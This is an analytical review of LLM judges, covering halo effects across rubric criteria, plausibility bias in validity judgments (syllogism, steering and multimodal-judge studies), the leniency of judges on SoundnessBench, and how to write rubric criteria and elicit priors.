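No LLM judge exceeded the more halo-prone human on either set. But the human figures rose from 0.00–0.26 when the statistical model contained only people to 0.36–0.59 when it also contained LLM judges, although the people's scores were the same. This may be because the combined model estimated each essay's quality from the scores of eleven LLM judges and two people. A person who liked an essay more than the LLMs did would have positive residuals on every trait, and the calculation would count that disagreement as halo, so the check may favour the LLM judges.

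Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved until somebody preregisters and runs a same-essay comparison, and admits that the check might never have happened if the first result had gone the other way. For now, there's no good evidence that LLM judges show more halo than trained raters. But trained raters show plenty, so this is little reassurance for anyone who needs a rubric to produce independent scores.

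### Finance papers

Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, found much weaker correlations. They had GPT-4o referee 276 papers from the 2024 meetings of the American Finance Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research. A short prompt asked for a referee report, a recommendation, scores from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and an overall score from 0 to 100. The model returned all of this in one call, with the report first, so an early impression could have influenced every score. The researchers averaged the scores from four calls per paper.

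| | Originality | Significance | Correctness | Exposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | 0.29 | | | |
| Correctness | 0.05 | −0.08 | | |
| Exposition | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.41 | |
| Overall score | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

These correlations are low and uneven, whereas Thorndike thought his raters' correlations were too high and too even. With 276 papers, the 95% interval around the 0.05 correlation between correctness and originality runs from about −0.07 to 0.17, so a strong link between the two scores is very unlikely in this sample. The researchers found a similar pattern in 41 accounting papers, where correctness correlated −0.13 with originality and 0.01 with significance. That sample is too small to add much, since the interval around −0.13 runs from about −0.42 to 0.19.

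Lu and colleagues also compared the scores with later publication. Papers with higher correctness or exposition scores were more likely to appear in one of the top three finance journals within two years, but originality and significance scores had no detectable relation to publication there. If all four scores had reflected one general impression, they should have predicted publication about equally well. However, only 18 of the 276 papers reached those journals, and the estimates for correctness and originality are a little under two standard errors apart.

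GPT-5 showed the same split between correctness on one side and originality and significance on the other. It also gave every finance paper a lower correctness score than GPT-4o did, by 1.74 points on average, while its exposition scores were nearly the same. Two judges can evidently differ in strictness on one criterion but not on another. Both models gave an average overall score of 81.9, so GPT-5's lower correctness scores had no visible effect on its total.

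The published correlations imply that a linear rule based on the four scores leaves about 26% of the variance in GPT-4o's overall score unexplained, almost exactly the figure for GPT-4o-mini on chat answers. The match may be a coincidence, because averaging four calls should make the finance scores easier to predict. Still, a judge's criterion scores can be fairly distinct while its overall score doesn't quite follow from them.

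The correlation of 0.41 between correctness and exposition is the most concerning one for scoring soundness. It could arise because sounder papers really are better written (true halo), or because fluent writing makes weak methods look better than they are.

### Why the figures differ so much

| | Feuer and colleagues | *LLM Judges as Raters* | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | Chat answers, each against a baseline | Student essays | Papers at selective conferences |
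| Scale | Five steps, relative | Six steps, absolute | 0 to 10, absolute |
| What the judge writes first | A short justification per criterion | Nothing | A full referee report |
| Correlation between criteria | Above 0.93 for most pairs | 0.48–0.79 raw, 0.15–0.49 residual | −0.08 to 0.41 |

The spread of quality among the texts probably matters most. Suppose each criterion score is the sum of the text's general quality and something specific to that criterion. If *g* is the standard deviation of general quality across the texts and *s* is the standard deviation of the specific part, the correlation between two criteria is

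r = g² / (g² + s²)

With *s* fixed at 1, the correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.20 when *g* falls from 4 to 0.5. This drop comes from a change in the texts, with the same judge and rubric.

The models that Feuer and colleagues compared ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M will lose to GPT-4 on correctness, completeness and style, so even a fair judge would score it lower on all three. In a further test, judges scored one criterion at a time, and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same although the scores changed a lot. The researchers concluded that scoring the criteria together hadn't caused the problem. The ranking could also have stayed the same because better models are better at most things.

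The finance papers are at the other extreme, because programme committees had already rejected the weak ones. GPT-4o's correctness scores had a standard deviation of only 0.36 on the 0-to-10 scale, and four-fifths of them lay between about 8 and 8.75. When scores are this close together, random variation between calls makes up more of the differences and weakens every correlation. Even so, the true correlation between correctness and originality, measured at 0.05, probably isn't strong. Correctness correlated 0.56 with the overall score and originality 0.48, so neither score is pure noise. If the errors in different scores are independent, these figures limit the correction for noise, and the corrected correlation can't be more than 0.05 / (0.56 × 0.48), or about 0.2. The limit is looser if random variation in a call raises all its scores at once.

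Selection can also make unrelated qualities negatively correlated. Suppose half of all submissions are original, half are correct, and the two qualities are unrelated. A committee that accepts any paper with at least one of them will accept equal numbers of papers that are both, only original and only correct. Among the accepted papers, originality and correctness have a correlation of −0.5, so a judge whose scores for them were uncorrelated would be adding halo. Real committees don't select this neatly, but the near-zero correlation still doesn't prove, as Lu and colleagues claim, that the model makes two separate judgments.

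The wording of the criteria also affects how closely the scores correlate. In the chat rubric, correctness includes following any instructions about style and formatting, and the definitions of both correctness and conciseness state that short answers typically score higher, so some correlation is built in. In the finance prompt, the judge rates how large the contribution would be "if the results are correct", which encourages it to set correctness aside while scoring significance. The prompt's correctness question, whether the work is "scientifically convincing", is looser, since a reader could find a well-run trial unconvincing because of what it claims. None of the three rubrics has a scale for prior plausibility, so we can't tell from these correlations whether disbelief in a claim lowers its validity score.

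Newer judges don't explain the gap between the chat and finance results, because Lu and colleagues' main judge was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a close relative of the GPT-4o-mini in the chat study. The choice of model does matter when everything else is the same. On the Brazilian essays, residual halo was 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Halo fell from 0.38 to 0.16 in the upgrade from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 in the upgrade from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The usual check, agreement with human totals, would not have revealed the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and Nova 2 Lite, whose correlations with those totals were 0.51 and 0.50.

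The output format could also matter. A judge that has just written a referee report can base each score on specific remarks, while the essay judges had to return only numbers. No one has varied the format alone across the three tasks, so its effect is unknown.

### Reviews of machine-learning papers

Other measurements from 2026 suggest that LLMs often use a narrow range of scores when they review research. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compares three LLMs with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The LLMs used a narrower part of the rating scale than the human reviewers did, and none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those accepted as talks.

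*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) groups papers by one human reviewer's rating, then plots the average scores on each criterion from the other human reviews and from reviews written entirely by an LLM. The LLM reviews had higher scores in every group, and their soundness, presentation, contribution and overall scores hardly rose as the first reviewer's rating rose. Scores that barely respond to quality won't reflect much true halo (real correlation between the criteria), so if they do move together on individual papers, the judge is the more likely cause. Group averages can't show whether they do, because a judge that gave every paper nearly the same scores would produce flat lines with or without halo.

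Agreement with human reviewers is also a poor test of independence. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLMs with human reviewers on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, adding advice for senior reviewers on being selective cut the average gap between its overall ratings and the human ones from 1.46 points to 0.20, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. The judge became stricter but not much better at telling papers apart, and a uniform change in strictness has no effect on halo.

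A judge can agree well with humans on each criterion without separating the criteria. Suppose human soundness and contribution scores correlate 0.6, and a judge's soundness score correlates 0.5 with the human one. If the judge copies its soundness score as its contribution score, the copy will still correlate about 0.3 with human contribution scores, which would look like modest success. A better check is whether the judge's contribution score agrees more closely with human contribution scores than with human soundness scores. The copied score would fail, because it correlates only about 0.3 with human contribution scores but 0.5 with human soundness scores. ICLR publishes its reviewers' scores for both criteria, so anyone can run this check on a judge.

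## Does plausibility change judgments of validity?

An experiment can show whether an unbelievable claim lowers a study's validity score, which correlations between scores can't do. Researchers keep the study's methods fixed, change its claim or result, and compare the validity scores. They have run such experiments on human reviewers since the 1970s. For language models, the closest experiments use logic puzzles, where there is no dispute about which arguments are valid.

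### Human reviewers

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short invented manuscript to 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described an experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop, an effect that behaviourists firmly denied. All the reviewers got the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney randomly assigned which results they saw. In the positive version, the rewarded children kept more interest than children who had only had access to the activity. The negative version swapped the two groups' data.

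Reviewers rated the methodology 4.2 on average in the positive version and 2.4 in the negative version, on a scale from 0 to 6. The difference of 1.8 points is large, at about 0.8 standard deviations, but very uncertain. The 95% interval, calculated from the reported t statistic of 2.06, runs from roughly 0.1 to 3.5 points. The paper prints a slightly different interval, which is mistakenly centred on the t statistic instead of the difference. A test across all five versions of the manuscript found no significant difference in methodology ratings. Reviewers who saw no results gave an average rating of 3.4, so the positive result may have raised ratings and the negative result may have lowered them.

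A typing error in the manuscript provided more evidence. The text described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table showed twelve children. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers with the positive version mentioned the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 with the negative version. Reviewers apparently looked harder for faults when they disliked the result.

Mahoney's study doesn't clearly separate disbelief from dislike, though. Mahoney inferred the reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for, and the negative result threatened their school of psychology as well as contradicting what they expected. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a note from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a larger trial with a similar problem. Emerson and colleagues had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals assess a trial report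 that gave either a positive finding or no difference between treatments. Reviewers scored the methods higher in the positive version and found more errors in the no-difference version. But a finding of no difference is easy to believe, so they may simply have preferred positive findings. The size of such effects is also in doubt, since Discover magazine reports that a later preregistered experiment with dummy submissions found smaller effects than earlier studies generally had.

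The experiment closest to the two sound migraine trials varied the treatment instead of the result. In *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*, Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) wrote two versions of a short report on treating obesity, identical except that one tested an orthodox treatment and the other an unconventional one. They randomly assigned each of 398 reviewers to one version. Times Higher Education describes the invented trial as methodologically sound and says the study seems, at first reading, to support the complaint that editors won't publish even rigorous research on unconventional therapies.

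Any difference in how reviewers received the two versions must come from the treatment, but that doesn't necessarily mean the treatment changed their judgments of validity. A reviewer could think the two trials equally well made and still consider the one on the unconventional therapy less worth publishing. Only a separate score for the methods can distinguish these explanations. Mahoney and Emerson each asked reviewers for one, but neither measured how plausible reviewers found the result.

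### Believable and unbelievable syllogisms

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, even if every statement in it is false. Psychologists can therefore make four kinds of argument by combining valid or invalid logic with a believable or unbelievable conclusion. In experiments since the 1980s, people have often accepted an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. This is a *content effect*, also called belief bias.

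Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that language models did better on syllogisms when the conclusion was believable. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, repeated the test on ten newer open models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 possible pairs of premises and kept 30% for testing. Each model answered "valid" or "invalid", directly in one condition and after reasoning step by step in another.

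The table gives an example of each kind of argument and how often Qwen2.5-32B called arguments of that kind valid. (The validity of the second example depends on the usual assumption that canines exist.)

| Example | Kind | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. So some dogs are canines. | Valid, believable | 100% | 98.7% |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats. | Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% |
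| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines. | Invalid, believable | 32.5% | 13.3% |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. So no dogs are canines. | Invalid, unbelievable | 2.0% | 0% |

When the model answered directly, a believable conclusion made it 39.1 percentage points more likely to call a valid argument valid, and 30.5 points more likely to call an invalid one valid. Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect as the average of these two gaps, here 34.8 points. The effect would be 0 if believability had no influence on the model's answers, and 100 if it alone determined them.

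Across the ten models, the effect of plausibility on validity judgments ranged from 6.3 to 41.8 points when models answered directly, and from about zero to 14.7 points when they reasoned first. Qwen3-32B had the smallest effect without reasoning, and reasoning did not change it. Plausibility therefore does change judgments of validity, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and on whether it reasons before answering.

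### What happens inside the models

At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*. To find how models represent validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the activations for arguments that a model labeled valid and subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid. The result is a vector, a direction in the space of activations that points from "invalid" to "valid". They also had the models label single statements as true or false, and computed a plausibility vector the same way.

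The validity and plausibility vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity between about 0.5 and 0.64 in Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity between the validity vector and vectors from two unrelated tasks was between −0.17 and 0.13.

The similarity also affected the models' answers. When the researchers added or subtracted the plausibility vector at certain late layers while a model was judging validity, they could reverse most of the verdicts in nine of the ten models and about half in the other, Qwen3-4B. Models with more similar vectors also had larger content effects, by about 5.6 points for each 0.1 increase in similarity, after controlling for whether the model reasoned first.

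One alternative explanation is that both vectors partly encode a general "yes". Answering "valid" or "true" expresses agreement. In the two comparison tasks, the model judged whether a request was harmful and which of two terms was broader, and neither judgment involves agreeing with anything. A shared direction for agreement could produce the similarity and the reversed verdicts without any specific confusion between validity and plausibility, but it would less easily explain why the similarity predicts the content effect.

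Reasoning reduced the content effect but not the similarity between the vectors for validity and plausibility. The models seem to have reached better answers without separating the two concepts, and Bertolazzi and colleagues don't know why. It would be risky to assume that the effect stays small on tasks that are harder to reason through than syllogisms.

The researchers then tried to separate the concepts by adding a third vector, the average activation during the validity task minus the average during the plausibility task. At the best layer, this cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect for direct answers from 34.8 to 7.2 points but raised its accuracy only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model still made nearly as many mistakes, but they depended much less on whether the conclusion was believable, an improvement that accuracy alone would barely show.

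In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), Valentino, Kim and colleagues tested a different vector on eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The vector was the difference between a model's average activations when it answered correctly and when it answered wrongly. They multiplied it by a number between −3 and 3 and added it to the activations about three-quarters of the way through the model. They generated about 16,000 syllogisms from a dictionary of related concepts, and used 2,400 to compute the vector and 2,400 to test it.

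The best setting for each model often helped a great deal, but not always:

| Model, direct answers | Accuracy before → after | Content effect before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8%, no improvement | 17.5, no improvement |
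| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3%, no improvement | 7.1, no improvement |

These content effects aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because half of Valentino and colleagues' measure is the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments that are equally believable. A model that ignored content and called every argument valid would therefore have a content effect of 50 points. Some of the improvement may come from correcting a general bias towards one answer.

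That tendency also explains why the method failed on two models. A negative multiplier generally made models more accurate on valid arguments and a positive one on invalid arguments, so no single setting could help with both. The researchers therefore chose the sign separately for each argument. They compared the model's activations on the argument with stored examples and set the sign based on whether the most similar examples were mostly valid or invalid. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the content effect fell only from 7.1 to 5.2 and accuracy didn't change.

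The Llama result suggests that the model's activations contained better information about validity than its answers did. But the method is close to training a separate validity classifier and pushing the model towards the classifier's answer. It needs labelled examples of valid and invalid arguments, which are easy to generate for syllogisms but hard to obtain for research papers.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead of steering the model raised the content effect of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 14.4 to 65.1 points. The steering vectors transferred poorly to other logic tasks. On a test of reasoning from several premises, they improved accuracy by 4 points for Llama 3.2 1B and about 3 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but lowered it by 10 for Gemma 2 9B. A vector made from syllogisms is therefore unlikely to work unchanged in a paper reviewer, and people who use a model through a company's API usually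 can't change its activations.

### A lower bar or a weaker eye

A plausibility leak could change how good the work must be before a judge accepts it, or it could make the judge worse at telling good work from bad. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured these two effects separately in 14 models that take both images and text.

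Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations, with 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. The researchers kept each answer fixed and varied its explanation. In this study, "plausible" describes how well an explanation reads as a reason for the answer, not how likely a claim was beforehand.

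| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when it came with an explanation. An ordinary justification had about the same effect as arguments built with 41 persuasion techniques. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more correct answers, which offset most of the extra mistakes.

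Signal detection theory provides a way to separate the two possible effects. It treats the judge as having an internal sense of how correct an answer is, and accepting answers above some bar. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, *C* is the share of correct answers it rejects, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve, then

discriminability d′ = z(W) − z(C)

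criterion c = ½ × (z(W) + z(C))

A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily. On the table's averages, an ordinary justification moves *c* from about −0.46 to −0.84 and d′ from about 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each judge and also found that *c* moved clearly towards acceptance, with no clear average change in d′.

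The effect depended on the explanation's content. Generic text with no information about the question made judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The effect also varied between judges. The share of wrong answers rejected fell by about 20 points on average for open models and by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models. It rose for the other two, by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, depending on the kind of explanation.

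Syllogisms may involve both kinds of change. Applying the same formulas to Qwen3-14B's direct answers gives a *c* of −0.3 for believable conclusions and 0.8 for unbelievable ones, so its bar for calling an argument valid was much higher when the conclusion was unbelievable. But d′ also fell from 3.3 to 2.2. These figures are rough because the test set had only 384 arguments across the four kinds.

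An editor can correct for a moved bar by changing the pass mark only if the bar moves by the same amount for every paper. Suppose a judge gives sound trials two points more than flawed ones, and believable claims three points more than unbelievable ones. It will rank sound trials above flawed ones if all the trials are of drugs, or if all are of homeopathy. But in a mixed pile it will rank a flawed drug trial above a sound homeopathic one, and no single pass mark can fail the first and pass the second.

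### From puzzles to research papers

None of these experiments on models changed a research paper's claim while keeping its methods fixed, as Resch and colleagues did for human reviewers. We therefore can't infer from them whether an LLM judge would score the validity of the two sound migraine trials differently, or by how much.

Plausibility may affect judgments of validity less in reviewing than in the syllogism studies. Nearly all the models in those studies are much less capable than those of late 2026, and even in them, reasoning removed much of the effect. Reviewing models can usually reason too. A rubric can also direct their attention to randomisation and blinding, whereas the unbelievable conclusion of a syllogism makes up a third of the text.

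However, reasoning probably helps more with syllogisms than with research papers, because syllogisms can be checked by a procedure that gives the right answer, while no procedure settles whether 35% dropout invalidates a trial. In the image experiment, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers even when judges had to reason before giving a verdict. A research paper is largely an explanation of why its claim is right, so a judge of papers always sees such an explanation.

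Correct answers are also less clearly defined in research. A syllogism's validity doesn't depend on whether its content is believable, so any effect of believability on the judgment is an error. For a trial, a difference in validity scores between more and less plausible findings is clearly an error only if the rubric limits validity to the visible design.

### Lenient judges

*SoundnessBench*, the largest test of soundness judgments, had 12 models classify its research proposals as high or low in soundness. With a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals and 91.8% of the high-soundness ones. This leniency might make a penalty for implausible claims seem a minor concern.

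The original labels came from reviewers who had seen the full papers, but that doesn't seem to explain the models' leniency. Twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, and the models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers called unsound. The models do take some account of methods. When the benchmark's developers gave 100 sound proposals experiments that badly mismatched their hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

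A stricter prompt, which made low soundness the default, cut the approval rate to 19.9% for low-soundness proposals and 36.2% for high-soundness ones. By the formulas above, these averages imply that *c* rose from about −1.0 to 0.6, while d′ fell from about 0.75 to 0.5. So the strict prompt mostly made the models less willing to approve proposals of either kind. GPT-5.4 went from approving three-quarters of the high-soundness proposals to approving none. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, rejecting 72% of the low-soundness proposals with the strict prompt while still approving 66% of the high-soundness ones.

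A judge can be lenient overall and still penalize implausible claims. Suppose 80% of flawed proposals make believable claims, and a judge approves 80% of those but only 50% of the flawed proposals with unbelievable claims. It then approves 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of flawed proposals overall, which matches the average in *SoundnessBench* despite the 30-point gap. The benchmark doesn't vary plausibility, so its results are compatible with a gap of this size or with none.

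Some of the leniency might be a plausibility effect. The models saw each proposal's hypothesis and experimental plan. In machine-learning papers, the hypothesis is often that a new method will improve on an older one, which is easy to believe. If models judge believable claims more leniently, most of these proposals would benefit.

Leniency also makes a leak harder to see in yes-or-no decisions. Llama 3.3 70B approved 98% of the low-soundness proposals under the standard prompt. If an unbelievable claim raised its approval threshold by one standard deviation, its approval rate would fall only to about 85%. A leak of the same size would take a judge that approves half of the flawed proposals down to 16%.

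## Writing the criteria for validity, evidence and prior plausibility

A rubric can merge two qualities in one definition. In *Agentic-Ideation*, Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose research ideas, then had four LLM judges score the ideas for novelty, significance, feasibility and overall quality. They defined feasibility as "technical soundness and likelihood of success". A plan for the homeopathic trial would be technically sound but unlikely to succeed. A judge could justify a score at either end of the scale, because the trial's randomisation and blinding fit the top level, which describes a rigorous methodology, while the homeopathic tablet fits the bottom level, which covers methods that contradict "established principles".

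The merger also makes the results hard to interpret. The trained model's ideas averaged 6.12 out of 10 for feasibility, against 5.63 for the best rival system, and Zhao and colleagues take the gain as a sign that the ideas are technically sound. But the judges could have given the same scores to ideas that were more likely to succeed without having better methods.

A second, subtler example comes from *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). It defined validity as scientific and methodological soundness, and added whether the approach "can plausibly support the central hypothesis or claim". One reader will take this to mean that the design could support the claim if the claim were true, and another that the claim is likely to find support. The homeopathic trial meets the first criterion but not the second.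 The only scale anchors were "poor", "average" and "excellent", which fit either reading.

Three LLM judges scored 900 ideas with this prompt, and they were less consistent on validity than on any other criterion. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when judges differ only in overall strictness, was 0.40 for validity and between 0.48 and 0.62 for feasibility, significance and clarity. The ambiguous wording may be part of the reason, but validity may also be harder to judge. The vague anchors can't be the whole explanation, since feasibility had the same anchors and reached 0.62.

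Fuller anchors may help. When Wang and colleagues had judges score novelty on a scale with a description for each level, agreement on the actual scores was 0.65, compared with 0.10 to 0.57 for the four criteria above. However, they used different judges and five levels instead of ten, and they gave the judges the relevant earlier papers.

### The validity criterion, step by step

The judge should first state the inference in one sentence. For the homeopathic trial, this could be "in these patients, the tablet reduced monthly migraine days more than the placebo did". Without this step, one judge may assess that claim and another may assess "homeopathy works", which no single trial could establish.

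The judge then *lists the threats* to the inference, meaning specific ways the result could have come about even if the inference were false. It should start with a fixed list, so that it looks for the same faults in every trial. Any threat the judge adds should still be a threat if the tablet contained the established drug. Losing a third of the participants in one arm would be a threat with either tablet, but the objection that "nothing this dilute can work" would no longer apply, so it belongs under prior plausibility.

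Each threat needs a quoted passage, and a program can check that the passage appears in the report. A judge with only a vague suspicion will have nothing to quote. If the report omits a detail, such as how the researchers randomised, the judge should answer "not reported" instead of "no". However, in Mahoney's experiment, the reviewers who disliked the result were the ones who noticed the typing error. They could have quoted it accurately, and a quotation requirement would not have made the other reviewers look harder.

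*Anchors* should describe things a reader can find in the study report. A reader can look up whether "at least 90% of patients in each arm completed the trial", whereas "excellent methodology" encourages scoring by general impression. The thresholds are partly arbitrary and will differ between fields, but they let an author see exactly which one the study missed.

Finally, the criterion lists what must not affect the score: how likely the claim is, which way the result went, and whether the work is new, important or well written.

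### One broad score or several checks

A criterion can be written as one broad question ("how valid is this study, from 1 to 5?") or as a set of yes-or-no checks. Koehler's experiments support using checks, since scientists' beliefs affected their general judgments more than their specific ones. None of the LLM studies discussed so far compares the two formats on the same papers.

Signal detection theory suggests why disbelief in a claim might affect checks for plainly stated features less than judgments of vague qualities. Suppose a feature is stated so plainly that reports with and without it are, on average, four standard deviations apart in the judge's impression, and the judge's threshold is halfway between them. The judge passes 98% of the reports that have the feature. If disbelief in the claim raises the threshold by one standard deviation, the judge passes 84%. For a vague quality,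 where the two groups are only one standard deviation apart, the same disbelief cuts the pass rate from 69% to 31%.

The benefit comes from asking about something plain, not from the yes-or-no format. "Is the methodology convincing?" is also a yes-or-no question, but other judgments would probably leak into the answer as badly as they do into a broad score.

Checks miss faults that nobody anticipated, so the rubric below leaves room to add one. They also don't record how severe a fault is, so a trial that kept 89% of its patients can fail the same check as one that kept 65%. Averaging the answers can make a study look good because it passed nine checks out of ten, even if the tenth was whether it had a comparison group. As with a total score, it is safer to turn the answers into a level by a rule set in advance.

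### Evidence for the claim, compared with what?

The question "How strong is the evidence?" doesn't specify the alternatives to the claim, so each judge will supply a different one. The criterion should name the alternatives and have the judge suppose that each is true in turn. Wang and colleagues used this kind of wording for significance, which their judges scored assuming that the idea "works as intended".

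For the positive homeopathic trial, the two main rival explanations are chance and a hidden flaw. On the figures used earlier, a positive result has a probability of 78.5% if the tablet works, 5% if it is useless and the trial has no flaw, and 50% if it is useless and the trial has a hidden flaw. The result therefore favours the claim over chance by about 16 to 1, but over a hidden flaw by only about 1.6 to 1. The combined ratio of 10.8 does not show this difference, which the author needs to know when deciding what to check next.

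The rival explanations depend on the trial's design. In the open-label trial, patients may have reported improvement because they knew they were being treated. This explanation predicts a positive result nearly as well as the claim does. In the double-blind trial, it predicts no difference between the arms, so the judge can set it aside.

The judge should also use the actual result and not just the word "positive". Let *z* be the reported effect divided by its standard error, and δ the value of *z* to expect if the tablet works as well as the researchers assumed when they planned the trial. Ignoring hidden flaws, the likelihood ratio against chance is

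LR = exp(zδ − δ²/2)

An 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm imply a δ of about 2.49. A result that just reaches the threshold, at a *z* of 1.64, then has a ratio of 2.7, while a result at a *z* of 3 has a ratio of 79. The figure of 16 is right only if all we know is that the trial was positive.

### Asking for the prior

Prior plausibility should be a probability, so that it can be used in Bayes' rule. The judge should also name the *reference class*, the set of earlier claims from which it takes a base rate. The homeopathic claim belongs to at least two such classes: claims about remedies diluted until no active ingredient is left, where the success rate might be 0.1%, and claims about migraine tablets that reach a placebo-controlled trial, where it might be 20%. With a likelihood ratio of 10.8, the claim's probability becomes 1.1% under the first prior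 and 73% under the second. Most readers will prefer the first class, but they can object to the judge's choice only if the judge has stated it.

The judge must estimate prior plausibility before seeing any results, including those in the title and abstract. If it sees the positive trial first, correctly updates to 1.1%, and reports that as its prior, anyone who then applies the likelihood ratio of 10.8 counts the trial twice and gets 10.5%.

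A model's training data may also include the published result. Wang and colleagues reduced a similar risk by using models from 2025 with papers from 2026, and someone eliciting priors could do the same.

### How good are models' priors and updates?

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses, for example, that a certain drug raises the activity of a specific gene in one line of cancer cells. A real experiment had tested each hypothesis. The model saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was supported.

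The table gives two measures. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a supported hypothesis gets a higher probability than an unsupported one.

| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rescaled | 0.206 | 0.736 |
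| Claude Opus 5, rescaled | 0.200 | 0.751 |
| Ibis0 classifier, trained on the task | 0.177 | 0.820 |

Both frontier models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were generally too low and scored worse than answering 50% every time. Rescaling the probabilities with a formula fitted to known outcomes fixed most of the problem and barely changed the ranking.

A likely cause is the reference class. Igoe and colleagues balanced the benchmark so that half of the hypotheses were supported, but only about 9% of all measurements in the drug data were significant. A model that gave most drug hypotheses a low probability may have judged the biology correctly and still been miscalibrated on the benchmark. This can't be the only cause, because telling the models to start from a 50% prior improved their calibration only modestly.

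The benchmark also measures how far each new result moves a model. If *p* is the model's probability before a result and *q* its probability after, then

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀ [ (q / (1 − q)) / (p / (1 − p)) ]

These weights are measured in decibans, and a likelihood ratio of 16 is about 12 decibans. Igoe and colleagues compared the weights with how often the hypotheses turned out to be supported, and summarised the comparison as a slope, β. A β of 1 means that updates were the right size on average, and a β of 0.5 means that they were twice as large as they should have been. Every model had a β below 1, from 0.13 for Qwen3 answering without reasoning to 0.89 for one of the trained models, with the frontier models in between. With a β of 0.13, a model that updates as if the likelihood ratio were 16 should have used a ratio of about 1.4.

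Some of this overreaction is random variation between calls, which pushes β down for any model that writes out its probabilities. Despite the large updates, Claude Opus 5's odds had moved towards the truth by a factor of only about 1.4 after all 16 results.

These findings are a reason not to measure the strength of evidence by asking a judge for its belief before and after a study. The change in belief is still useful as a check. If a judge gives a likelihood ratio of 16 but moves from 0.1% to 5%, the change implies a ratio of about 53, so at least one of its answers must be wrong.

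Priors also depend on what the model has just read. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, tests them, and counts a result as surprising if it shifts a model's belief by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5-mini's ordinary priors, about 85 of every 200 hypotheses were surprising. When the model read the 25 most similar earlier findings beforehand, the number fell by about 32, or 37%.

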